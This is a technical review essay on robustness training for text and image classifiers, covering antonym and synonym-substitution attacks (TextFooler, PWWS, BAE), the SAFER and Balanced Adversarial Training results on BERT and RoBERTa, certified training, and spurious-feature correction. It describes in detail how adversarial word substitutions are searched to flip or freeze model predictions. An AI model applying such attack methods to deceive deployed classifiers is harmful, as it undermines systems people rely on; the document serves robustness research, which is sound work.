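A classifier that gives little weight to a word will react little when someone replaces that word with its opposite. The toy sentiment classifier labels "the movie was bad" negative because the weight of "bad" (−1.0) outweighs that of "movie" (0.2). Suppose invariance training shrinks the weights of opinion words to a tenth and leaves "movie" alone. Replacing "good" with a synonym now changes the score very little, but the sum for "the movie was bad" is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the classifier labels the review positive. Its label now stays the same when "bad" replaces "good", which is an obstinate error that it did not make before the training.

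### Models that were too stable to begin with

Researchers found obstinate errors in ordinarily trained models before anyone connected them with robustness training. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) called models that answer questions about a passage "overly stable" under edits that change the meaning. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) tested dialogue models on edited technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Some edits should have changed the reply, such as replacing "install" with "uninstall" in "You need to install Ubuntu".

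One test of VHRED, a dialogue model, replaced words in messages with their antonyms and scored each reply by how well its technical verbs and nouns matched a human's reply to the unedited message. A model that reacted to the antonym should have scored lower, but VHRED's scores hardly changed (from 5.94 to 5.85 for verbs and from 3.52 to 3.56 for nouns). These scores are out of 100, so the model rarely matched the human reply even before the edit, and its scores had little room to fall. Comparing the replies themselves is more informative. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, replies before and after an antonym edit scored 0.66, against 0.58 for a harmless paraphrase. The model therefore changed its replies no more when the meaning changed than when only the wording did.

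A more extreme case was a model whose two copies had to exchange messages to find the one entry that their private lists had in common. When Niu and Bansal replaced every word except entity names with a random one, the copies succeeded in 95% of cases, compared with 94% for normal messages. Larger pretrained models did not remove the problem. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) changed artificial football reports so that a player "almost" scored, and asked who had scored the farthest goal. All twelve model configurations tested struggled, even on reports whose unedited version the model had understood.

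Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) offer one explanation from image classification in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built a network that can run backwards from its output to an image. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining internal information from another, and computed the image that would produce this combination. It looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the class probabilities of the first. They blame the cross-entropy loss, which does not train a network to use further evidence about the class once a few features predict the label well. A classifier therefore already ignores some changes of meaning before invariance training, and only the further changes it learns to ignore are a side effect of that training.

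### When a changed label is nearer than a harmless rewording

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argued in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that robustness training adds to failures to react when the meaning changes. One of their examples is a classifier that first turns every pixel of a handwritten digit black or white. Small changes in the shade of grey no longer affect it, but an image people read as a one and an image they read as a four can become identical after this step.

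Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned this into a general argument about distance. A measure of distance is aligned with the correct labels if

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

whenever x₁ has the same correct label as x and x₂ has a different one. Counting changed words fails this test. "The film was admirable" differs from "the movie was good" in two words, while "the movie was bad" differs from it in only one.

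Now suppose that training demands the same prediction for every text within a distance ε of the original.

1. If ε is 0, the demand covers only the original, and "the film was admirable" can still cause a fickle error.
2. If ε is 2, the demand covers "the film was admirable", but it also covers "the movie was bad", which must now keep the label "positive".
3. Setting ε to 1 combines both faults, since it covers "the movie was bad" and leaves out "the film was admirable".

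No value of ε avoids both kinds of error, so avoiding both requires a better measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could label any new text correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

The researchers tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, a program looked for the most similar training image of a different digit and altered the original to resemble it more closely, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people then labelled the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37 of the 100 images, and for 44 of another 50 that one of the researchers had edited by hand.

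A classifier with certified training had a guaranteed accuracy of 87% under changes of this size. It gave 96% of the program's images their original label, but agreed with the human labels on only 63%, or 60% according to the paper's introduction. It agreed with the human labels on 12% of the images edited by hand. The proof behind the guarantee was correct, but it guaranteed that the prediction would stay the same, and that prediction was wrong wherever the digit had become a different one.

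Ordinary networks also made many of these errors. On images with a new label and no pixel changed by more than 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while five defended networks did so between 0% and 19% of the time. When the program instead limited the number of changed pixels, the undefended network reached 80% and the defended ones 27% to 58%. Agreement fell as the training got stronger. Networks trained against changes of up to 0.2 also did worse than undefended ones on images with changes of 0.3 or more. So the invariance had spread beyond the changes used in training, which does not follow from the distance argument alone.

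Clean accuracy can stay high throughout, because other features still predict the label. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and hardly changes when each pixel moves by at most 0.4. As in the two-feature example, training moves weight towards a feature that the attacker cannot disturb. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this effect by also rotating and shifting the training images, which makes some of these features less useful. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

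### From pixels to words

Word vectors are misaligned with meaning in the same way. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (Zhou, Huang and Zhu, 2019) uses the example question "Which city in America is the largest in 1790s?" Replacing "America" with "Canada" makes the question unanswerable from the passage, but the network's representation of it barely changes because the two names have very similar vectors. Replacing "1790s" with "the nineties of the 18th century" changes the representation much more, even though the answer stays the same.

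Some adversarial training works directly on these vectors. FreeLB (2020) shifts a training text's vectors slightly in a direction that makes the model more likely to err, and trains the model to keep its prediction. *CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained with and without FreeLB on texts edited by the TextFooler attack and on contrast sets, in which people had made small edits that changed the correct label. SNLI, like MNLI, is a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

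| Model and data | Accuracy on synonym edits, ordinary → FreeLB | Accuracy on label-changing edits, ordinary → FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 88.7% → 91.9% | 89.8% → 87.7% |
| BERT, SNLI | 48.6% → 56.1% | 73.0% → 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 93.9% → 95.2% | 93.0% → 92.6% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 55.1% → 58.1% | 75.2% → 74.6% |

The loss appears in all four comparisons, and the new labels should be reliable because people wrote the edits. But the losses are small, and the results include no measure of variation between runs. The ordinary models' scores also match those in a later comparison, where the researchers chose the learning rate that did best on the contrast set. If the FreeLB models did not go through the same selection, part of the loss comes from that choice.

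The distance argument is harder to apply to training on synonym lists. A correct list for "good" does not contain "bad", so the model is never trained to make the same prediction for "the movie was good" and "the movie was bad". Any effect on antonyms must come from invariance spreading beyond the perturbation set, as it did on MNIST. This could plausibly happen because randomly replacing words while keeping the label fixed makes individual words less reliable as evidence. In a task with sentence pairs, the model may then rely more on features such as the overall similarity of the two sentences, which a single antonym barely changes.

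### SAFER under synonym and antonym attacks

Chen and colleagues tested for this spread in 2022 using SAFER, which trains on random synonym replacements. They describe their work as the first on the trade-off in language processing, although the FreeLB comparison had appeared a year earlier. Their two main tasks were MNLI and Quora Question Pairs, in which the model judges whether two questions are duplicates. They chose tasks with sentence pairs because replacing one word with an antonym is likely to change the relation between the two sentences.

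The synonym attack could replace any number of words, starting with those that mattered most to the prediction. It chose replacements from each word's nearest neighbours in a standard set of word vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Each replacement had to be the same part of speech and keep the sentence similar overall. SAFER drew its training replacements from the same lists of neighbours. The antonym attack could replace only one word, with an antonym from the dictionary database WordNet, and it succeeded if the prediction stayed the same. In one case, the model was 99.3% confident that "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles" followed from a sentence about employers, and 99.5% confident after "employee" replaced "employers".

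Chen and colleagues left out MNLI pairs labeled "neutral" and Quora pairs that were not duplicates, because replacing a word with its antonym would seldom change those labels. They trained with SAFER for 15 epochs, or passes through the training data, and averaged three runs. They also tested A2T, Yoo and Qi's 2021 adversarial training method, and used SAFER in two smaller comparisons, on SNLI and the paraphrase dataset MRPC. The table gives attack success rates.

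| Data and model | Synonym attack, ordinary → SAFER | Antonym attack, ordinary → SAFER | Antonym attack, A2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | 36.6% → 10.6% | 57.5% → 63.3% | 56.5% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 30.9% → 10.0% | 55.9% → 67.2% | 56.8% |
| Quora, BERT | 21.2% → 4.8% | 44.9% → 50.1% | 36.3% |
| Quora, RoBERTa | 18.9% → 4.9% | 40.5% → 46.1% | 42.4% |
| MRPC, BERT | 8.2% → 3.2% | 67.8% → 77.2% | – |
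| SNLI, BERT | 27.5% → 4.2% | 69.9% → 72.1% | – |

SAFER made the antonym attack more successful in every row, by between 2 and 11 percentage points. On MNLI the standard deviation across SAFER's runs was 1.6 points for BERT and 2.2 for RoBERTa, well below the increases of 5.9 and 11.3. The MRPC result is less certain because its standard deviation was 4.3 points. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points on MNLI and hardly changed on Quora, so checking it alone would have revealed little of the problem.

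A2T did not have the same effect. With A2T, the success rate of antonym attacks on MNLI stayed within about one point of the rate under ordinary training, and for BERT on Quora it fell by almost nine points. These figures appear without a standard deviation and probably come from single runs, so the drop on Quora may be partly chance. A2T also protected less against synonym attacks, which succeeded 21.7% of the time against BERT on MNLI, about twice the rate with SAFER. The side effect may therefore depend on how much invariance a method achieves, or on how it chooses its replacements. The experiment doesn't show which, but it does show that training on synonyms doesn't always make a classifier less responsive to antonyms.

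The trade-off also depends on the type of edit. When the attack added or removed negations, the trade-off appeared on Quora but not on MNLI. On a dataset of toxic comments, adding toxic words succeeded as an attack almost every time, which left no room to measure an increase. The SAFER evidence therefore covers only sentence pairs and is not direct evidence about sentiment or toxicity classifiers.

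Training with smaller batches (fewer examples processed before each update of the model's weights) gave lower synonym success, higher antonym success and lower clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to the synonym versions. Another possible explanation is that smaller batches mean more updates per epoch, so a model trained with them has had more invariance training by the same epoch. Comparing models after the same number of updates would help distinguish these explanations.

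### When an antonym leaves the label unchanged

The antonym attack counts an unchanged prediction as an error, which is right only if the antonym changed the correct label. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample in which "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies "we should have some outdoor activities", and still does when "bad" replaces "great". They say antonyms change the meaning most of the time but give no figure for how often the label changes.

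The search makes the problem worse because it tries one word after another until an antonym leaves the prediction unchanged. A good classifier should ignore an antonym that does not affect the correct label, so even a perfect classifier would have an antonym attack success rate above zero.

Invariance training could raise this rate without adding any errors. Suppose that in 30% of the texts, a word can be replaced with an antonym without changing the correct label, and that an ordinary classifier correctly keeps its prediction on 80% of these texts. If SAFER raises that share to 95%, the measured attack success rate rises by 0.30 × 0.15, or 4.5 points, because the classifier has improved. These numbers are invented, but a rise of that size would account for most of BERT's increase on MNLI and less than half of RoBERTa's. Human labels for a sample of the successful attacks would show how much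 of the increase comes from actual errors. The contrast sets in the FreeLB comparison had human labels, and losses there were at most 2.1 points, but that comparison used a different training method and a test that did not search for the model's errors.

### Balanced Adversarial Training

Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy that trains on synonyms and antonyms together. Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT) makes a random synonym version x_s and a random antonym version x_a of each training text x. It compares the network's internal representations of the three texts, using a distance d that runs from 0 to 1. The pairwise version of the loss is

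ℓ(f(x), y) + α · d(x, x_s) + β · max(0, m − d(x, x_a))

The middle term pulls the synonym version towards the original, and the last one pushes the antonym version away until it is at least a margin m from the original. The triplet version compares the two distances with each other:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

This penalty is zero only when the antonym version is at least m farther from the original than the synonym version is, which is the ordering an aligned distance requires.

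For example, suppose that d(x, x_s) is 0.3, d(x, x_a) is 0.2 and m is 1. With α = 1 and β = 1.2, the weights that worked best for BERT on MNLI, the pairwise penalty is 0.3 + 1.2 × 0.8 = 1.26. The triplet penalty with λ = 1 is 0.3 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.1. Margins close to 1 gave the best results. When m is 1 and no distance exceeds 1, neither maximum has any effect, so the two losses differ only in how they weight the distances. Differences between their results are then weak evidence about whether comparing pairs or triplets is better in principle.

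On MNLI, BAT lowered the success rate of antonym attacks from 56–57% to 33–39%. Synonym attacks succeeded 26–28% of the time, less often than with ordinary training (31–37%) but far more often than with SAFER (10–11%). On Quora, the antonym success rate fell to 13–22%, while the synonym success rate was about 16%, compared with 5% for SAFER. Clean accuracy stayed within one point of ordinary training in all these cases. Batch size made little difference to the triplet version on MNLI.

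The researchers plotted the representations of 500 MNLI examples in two dimensions to see what had changed inside the network. Both the synonym and the antonym versions lay close to the originals after ordinary training and after SAFER. The antonym versions lay farther away after BAT. The plot supports the researchers' account of how BAT works, but it does not show that SAFER pulled antonym versions closer to the originals than ordinary training did.

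Several features of the comparison favour BAT. It was trained on WordNet antonyms and tested with an attack that also used them, so the results do not show whether it would react to other changes of meaning. It was also trained for only two or three epochs, against SAFER's 15, which could explain part of its weaker protection against synonyms and part of its advantage on antonyms. Finally, a classifier can lower its antonym attack success rate by changing its prediction whenever a word is replaced with its opposite, even when the change is a mistake, as in the weather example.

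Earlier work had trained models to react to changes of meaning. Niu and Bansal penalized the dialogue models unless the original reply was sufficiently more probable after the original message than after the edited one. VHRED's verb score under antonyms then fell from 5.85 to 5.43, which is an improvement in this test. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) found that a reading model trained on more varied adversarial examples was still vulnerable to attacks with antonyms. The paper also gave the model explicit information about how words in the question and passage were related.

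CLINE, a method by Wang, Ding and colleagues, comes closest to BAT. It continues the pretraining of RoBERTa on general text, training the model to represent a sentence similarly when words are replaced with synonyms and differently when they are replaced with antonyms or random words. Accuracy on label-changing edits rose from 93.0% to 93.9% on IMDB and from 75.2% to 76.0% on SNLI, and accuracy on synonym edits also rose slightly. The gains are modest, but people wrote the label-changing edits in this test, so it did not simply repeat the replacements used in training. The models tested had not been trained with FreeLB, so the results do not show whether CLINE prevents the loss that FreeLB caused.

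A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of the SAFER result and no similar test of large language models. The review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that, in general, robust models capture fewer fine distinctions in the data, and that a defence against one class of attacks can increase vulnerability to others. The direct measurements for text still come from experiments on BERT and RoBERTa published in 2021 and 2022.

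## Transformations that change the label and features that carry real information

The SAFER experiments showed invariance spreading beyond the synonyms used in training. A simpler failure occurs when the designer chooses the wrong invariance, so that training can work as intended and still produce a worse classifier. For example, a synonym list for "riveting" may contain "baffling", which teaches the classifier to ignore a change that reverses a review's verdict. The classifier may also be trained to ignore a feature such as the rating "8/10", which sometimes misleads but is also real evidence of what the reviewer thought.

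### How often a synonym attack changes the label

In one film review, TextFooler replaced "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" with "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked crowd workers whether such changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and those of an attack based on a genetic algorithm 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4 ("agree"). They then tightened TextFooler's limits, for example by raising the required similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9. The ratings rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate against BERT on single sentences from film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

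Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, point out that such strict limits also exclude some replacements that people accept. They had workers rate 100 replacements from each of four attacks, shown in context. For TextFooler, the best of the four, only 24% of replacements had an average rating above "somewhat agree". An attack usually changes several words, and it preserves the meaning only if every replacement does. If the replacements are independent, only 5.8% of attacks with two replacements preserve the meaning, and 1.4% of those with three. Using the number of words each attack actually changed, Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks did not preserve the meaning. They think the true figure is higher, because people are less likely to accept several changes at once.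 However, acceptable replacements may cluster in the same texts, which would make it lower.

A sentiment classifier needs only the label to stay the same, which is a weaker condition. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested whether it does by asking 378 people to label short reviews as positive or negative, some of them altered by one of nine attacks. The table compares the two studies on the four attacks that both covered. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, while BERT-Attack and BAE use words that BERT predicts for the same position.

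| Attack | Replacements that keep the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Attacked texts that people give the original label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |
| No attack | – | 88.8% |

The attacks rank in the same order on both measures, but far more texts keep their label than keep their meaning. Across all nine attacks, people disagreed with the original label on 28.1% of the altered texts and 11.2% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. The number of changed words made no measurable difference to the label, although texts with more changes were less clear.

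For four of the nine attacks, including TextFooler, the rate at which people gave the original label did not differ significantly from the rate for unaltered text. Another of the four was the attack from the 2019 paper by Jia and colleagues, with a rate of 84.2%. Each attack received only about 210 judgements, so the study could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points. Jia and colleagues filtered out implausible replacements only when testing, so the share of invalid texts in their training set is probably higher.

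TextFooler and Jia and colleagues use word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart, so the main problem is loosely related words like "baffling" rather than opposites. A common explanation for invalid replacements, that word vectors place "good" near "bad" because the two words occur in similar contexts, applies to ordinary word vectors. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of words that TextFooler had changed in news articles. On average, WordNet listed 0.22 of the 30 as synonyms in the relevant sense, 1.01 as synonyms in another sense and none as antonyms. Another 1.55 were forms of the same word, and the remaining 27 had none of these relations to it. WordNet is a strict standard, though, and nobody rated the remaining 27, some of which may be acceptable.

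Dictionaries have a different weakness, which is that they list synonyms for every sense of a word. "Urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in some sentences but not in "I highly recommend it". Of 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in news articles, only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word. Automatic filters do not reliably remove the mismatches. Chiang and Lee found that a widely used measure of sentence similarity gave nearly the same scores whether synonyms or antonyms replaced the original words.

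### Invalid replacements as label noise

If the list of substitutes for "good" contains "bad", data augmentation adds "the movie was bad" to the training data as a positive review, an error called label noise. Suppose "bad" occurs in 100 negative reviews and augmentation adds 25 copies of positive reviews with "good" changed to "bad". One in five of the texts with "bad" is now labelled positive. With 100 such copies, the share is half, and the word no longer helps predict the label. Random labelling mistakes would weaken all evidence to a similar degree, but these mistakes are concentrated on opinion words, which a sentiment classifier needs most.

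Adversarial training makes this worse because it searches for the version with the highest loss. If the toy classifier's perturbation set also contains "the film was bad", the sum for that text is −1.4, its probability of being positive is 0.20, and its loss under the label "positive" is 1.62, above the previous maximum of 0.97. The search therefore returns this text, which the classifier has correctly scored as negative, and training pushes its score toward positive. The more strongly a classifier weights "bad" as negative, the higher this loss becomes.

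Certified training has no good solution to this problem. If "good" and "bad" are on each other's substitution lists, "the movie was bad" belongs to the perturbation sets of both a positive and a negative review. If the classifier gives it a probability p of being positive, the two losses are −ln p and −ln(1 − p). Their average is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69. The classifier therefore does best by ignoring the word and relying more on whatever else predicts the label, as in the two-feature example.

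Some evidence suggests that searches tend to select invalid replacements. *Double Perturbation* (2021) reports that people gave the same sentiment label before and after a synonym replacement for 85% of ordinary texts, but for only 71% of texts that a search had constructed so that the replacement would change the model's prediction. People therefore also changed their label in some of the model's apparent errors.

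The measured harm to accuracy is small. Morris and colleagues trained BERT on film-review sentences plus either 7,382 examples from TextFooler or 825 from their stricter version of it. Averaged over five runs, TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on the test set and the stricter ones slightly raised it. There were about nine times as many TextFooler examples, so the difference may be due to the number of examples as well as their quality.

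Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on texts with randomly replaced words, favouring the least similar replacements among those with a similarity above 0.5. Clean accuracy went from 94.6% to 94.8% on news topics and from 97.3% to 97.1% on Yelp reviews. The success rate of the TextFooler attack fell from 85% to 52% on news and from 90% to 30% on Yelp. Even poor replacements therefore need not lower clean accuracy, at least when every batch also contains the original texts. But a classifier could stop reacting to some opinion words with little effect on clean accuracy.

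### Certified networks on negation and sarcasm

Certified training can use a list of synonyms, or it can require the same prediction for every vector that differs from a word's vector by at most ε in each coordinate. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that networks trained the second way may resist small changes to the vectors and still fail on ordinary features of language. They used IBP to train 40 small networks, each with about 40,000 weights, on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Twenty were CNNs and 20 were fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole text.

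The tests covered negation, sarcasm and mixed sentiment, such as a sentence that praises an actor but condemns the film. One set of test sentences came from templates, such as "This [genre] movie is not [bad]", which counts as positive. The other came from a collection that Barnes and colleagues published in 2019. Each cell gives average accuracy after ordinary training, then after IBP with ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.01.

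| Network and test | Templates | Collected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, negation | 40.3% → 38.5% → 42.5% | 63.0% → 64.6% → 61.5% |
| Fully connected, mixed sentiment | 47.1% → 29.2% → 28.2% | 69.8% → 72.1% → 70.7% |
| Fully connected, sarcasm | 51.4% → 43.3% → 44.1% | 71.3% → 55.8% → 52.2% |
| CNN, negation | 37.5% → 49.5% → 47.2% | 45.5% → 50.8% → 43.2% |
| CNN, mixed sentiment | 47.6% → 54.0% → 44.9% | 55.1% → 45.9% → 55.1% |
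| CNN, sarcasm | 48.0% → 63.5% → 16.5% | 30.7% → 57.8% → 15.9% |

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska conclude that IBP networks perform about as well as ordinary ones or worse, which is a fair summary of very mixed results. Fully connected IBP networks lost 15 to 19 points on the collected sarcastic sentences, a difference reported as statistically significant. They also lost about 18 points on the mixed-sentiment templates but gained slightly on the collected sentences meant to test mixed sentiment.

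With IBP training, the CNNs gained 10 to 12 points on the negation templates, which is also statistically significant. However, the ordinary CNNs scored only 37.5% there, worse than guessing if the two labels are equally common. They probably classified "not bad" as negative because of the word "bad". A network that only reacted less to "bad" would move towards 50%, which is about where the IBP networks ended up. The gain therefore does not show that the IBP networks learned anything about "not".

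The sarcasm results for CNNs are the least reliable. With ε = 0.001, the average on the templates was 63.5%, but the standard deviation across networks was 40 points. The paper's two example sarcasm templates are both negative. If most of the others are too, the score mainly measures how often a network predicts "negative", which could vary greatly between training runs.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suggest that the losses arise because this kind of training biases a network towards nearest neighbours, making it treat a word like whatever lies close to it in the vector space. The same ε applies to every coordinate, so training suppresses small differences that separate two meanings along with those that don't matter. If "good" and "bad" differ mainly in a few coordinates, making a network less sensitive to all coordinates also makes it less sensitive to that difference.

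They offer this as a hypothesis, and the experiment tests it only indirectly. The vectors span a distance of about 3.17, while the larger ε allows a total range of only 0.02 in each coordinate, so few if any other words can fall within the limits. The vectors were also trained on SST-2, which should have moved "good" and "bad" apart. Any loss in these networks more likely comes from a general smoothing of their responses than from training that explicitly requires them to treat opposites alike.

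All of these networks were far smaller than BERT. An ordinary BERT model scored 79.3% on the negation templates and about 84.5% on the sarcasm templates. The paper has no IBP version of BERT to compare it with.

### The effect of a rating on the label

A rating in a film review raises a different problem, because the classifier should neither always use it nor always ignore it. If the text is clearly hostile, "8/10" may be a slip or a joke and should not decide the label, but if the text is ambiguous, the rating may be the best evidence available. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) proposes estimating how much such a feature affects the label and training the classifier to give it that much influence.

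They split each text into the feature T, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the rest of the text X. If g₀(X, T) is the true probability of a positive label, the average treatment effect of the feature is

τ = the average over texts of g₀(X, 1) − g₀(X, 0)

The average treatment effect, a term from medicine, is the average change in outcome that a treatment causes. Suppose that adding "8/10" to a review raises the probability of a positive label from 0.97 to 0.98 when the review is clearly favourable, from 0.05 to 0.10 when it is hostile and from 0.50 to 0.80 when it is ambiguous. The average treatment effect is then (0.01 + 0.05 + 0.30)/3 = 0.12. Simply comparing reviews with and without the rating would give a much larger difference, because people who award eight points also tend to write favourable sentences.

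A model trained on the data can make the same mistake by crediting the rating with what the sentences explain. Bansal and Sharma therefore add a correction to its estimate. They take the model's remaining errors, Y − g(X, T), and weight them so that rare combinations, such as a high rating in a hostile review, count more. The classical weights are 1/P for texts with the feature and −1/(1 − P) for texts without it, where P is the probability that a text like X contains the feature. If P is 0.01, a single text gets a weight of 100, which makes the estimate unstable. Bansal and Sharma instead train a network to produce the weights α directly, by minimising the average of

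α(X, T)² − 2(α(X, 1) − α(X, 0))

This has its minimum at the correct weights and does not require dividing by a small probability. In a test on toxic comments with an artificial feature whose true effect was 0.50, the estimate from an ordinary BERT model was off by 0.17 when only 5% of texts broke the usual pattern. The error was 0.31 with the classical weights and 0.02 with the learned weights.

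The estimate can then serve as the target of a penalty on the classifier f:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · (f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) − τ)²

When τ is zero, this is a consistency penalty on the squared difference between two outputs. With τ = 0.12, a classifier that changes its output by 0.40 when the rating appears has a penalty of 0.28², or 0.078, before multiplication by λ. A classifier that doesn't react to the rating also has a small penalty, 0.014. But the target change is 0.12 for every text, while the true effect in the example ranges from 0.01 to 0.30, so the penalty corrects the average reliance on the rating without teaching the classifier when the rating is useful.

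The reported results come from a related method that uses data augmentation, which Bansal and Sharma found easier to scale. It adds the feature to texts that lack it, removes it from texts that have it, and changes enough labels to reproduce the estimated effect. If τ is 0.12 and half of the texts without a rating are negative, 24% of those negative texts become positive when the method adds a rating. The method picks these texts at random, so a clearly hostile review is as likely to get the new label as an ambiguous one. In effect, this adds a controlled amount of label noise, and the added texts count one tenth as much as the originals.

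### Accuracy when the rating misleads

For the IMDB test, Bansal and Sharma kept only reviews containing a rating of 2 to 4 or 7 to 9. They replaced the high ratings with a marker and deleted the low ones, so that the marker's presence or absence predicted the sentiment with 90% accuracy. Most reviews were either negative without the marker or positive with it. The two minority groups were negative reviews with the marker and positive reviews without it. The table gives BERT's accuracy, averaged over three runs.

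| Training | Negative, no marker | Negative, marker | Positive, no marker | Positive, marker | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5% | 5.8% | 20.8% | 99.9% | 89.0% |
| Marker removed from the input | 82.0% | 79.4% | 69.3% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| Augmentation, effect set to zero | 94.6% | 33.3% | 46.8% | 97.3% | 89.3% |
| Augmentation, estimated effect | 95.5% | 15.3% | 43.3% | 99.3% | 89.4% |

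The ordinary classifier nearly always followed the marker, even when the marker contradicted the text. Augmentation with the estimated effect improved accuracy on both minority groups without lowering overall accuracy. But setting the effect to zero did the same and helped the minority groups more. On negative reviews with a marker, accuracy was 33.3% with the effect set to zero and 15.3% with the estimated effect. So this experiment does not show that the estimated effect is a better target than zero.

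Part of the reason may be that the estimate for IMDB was 0.53, far more than a rating should add to a full review. Reviews without a marker had originally contained a low rating, so the marker's absence was also strong evidence of the label. Setting the effect to zero also did not make the classifier invariant to the marker. If it had, accuracy on negative reviews would hardly depend on the marker, as with the classifier trained without it.

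Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the test set has the same correlation as the training data. A program that used only the marker would score about 90%, more than any classifier in the table. The ten-point loss from removing the marker shows that the marker is informative in this dataset, but not that the classifier should rely on it elsewhere.

The estimated effect did slightly better on CivilComments, a dataset of comments for detecting toxic language. Bansal and Sharma selected the data so that the word "kill" was strongly associated with toxicity. Augmentation with the estimated effect, 0.16, gave an overall accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 78.9% for an effect of zero and 79.4% for ordinary training. On harmless comments containing "kill", the worst-affected minority group, accuracy was 10.1% with the estimated effect, 11.6% with an effect of zero and 5.8% with ordinary training.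 A method that gives extra weight to the groups with the most errors reached 44.9% on these comments, but its overall accuracy was only 73.2%. Using the estimated effect therefore preserved overall accuracy but left most of the errors on this minority group uncorrected.

### When the correct label really is invariant

Developers often decide to train for invariance because a feature predicts the label and they suspect that it shouldn't. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a small model of restaurant reviews to show why the correlation alone cannot settle whether to do so. Each review names a food, adds "was" or "wasn't", and ends with an adjective. Suppose that 80% of pizza reviews are positive but only 20% of sushi reviews are. "Pizza" is then informative about the label, but changing the food, like changing the genre of a film, would not change whether a given review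 is favourable. Eisenstein calls this counterfactual invariance, a term from Veitch and colleagues (2021). Invariance training is appropriate here because the correlation could easily reverse among reviewers with other tastes.

Conversely, a change of wording can reverse the label even when the word involved is uninformative by itself. Suppose "wasn't" appears in one in ten positive reviews and one in ten negative reviews. Changing "was" to "wasn't" would still reverse the label of almost any review, but a developer who looked only at correlations would have no reason to think the classifier needs this word.

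| Feature | Predicts the label by itself | Changing it can change the correct label | Should the classifier ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza" or "sushi" | yes | no | yes |
| "delicious" | yes | yes | no |
| "wasn't", equally common under both labels | no | yes | no |

Eisenstein argues against a proposal by Gardner and colleagues (2021) that every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. In his model, all such correlations disappear only if negation is exactly as common as its absence and the foods are perfectly balanced. Real text will almost never meet these conditions, and even if it did, the classifier would still need "wasn't" and "delicious". He concludes that identifying a spurious feature requires knowledge of the task.

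Negation is also an example of a feature that can be necessary without determining the label by itself. Bansal and Sharma, who adopt a similar view, report that Joshi, Pan and He (2022) classify features by whether they are necessary or sufficient for the label. "Wasn't" is necessary for understanding "the pizza wasn't delicious" but not sufficient, because the label also depends on the adjective. "Pizza" is neither necessary nor sufficient. When a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, negation words and shared vocabulary can both mislead it, yet removing them can lower its accuracy because it needs to combine them with the rest of the text. Training it to ignore such a feature would remove useful information along with the misleading shortcut.

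A feature's effect on the label also depends on what the label records. Eisenstein notes that the text may cause the label or the label may cause the text. If an annotator judges whether a review is favourable, a rating in the text can influence that judgement, so its effect is greater than zero. If the label records what the reviewer thought before writing, editing "8/10" out of the review cannot change it, so the effect is zero. The rating is still excellent evidence of the reviewer's opinion, and a classifier made invariant to it would discard that evidence. This is worthwhile only if ratings are likely to become less reliable where the classifier is used. Bansal and Sharma assume that the text causes the label, and acknowledge that this may not hold for IMDB.

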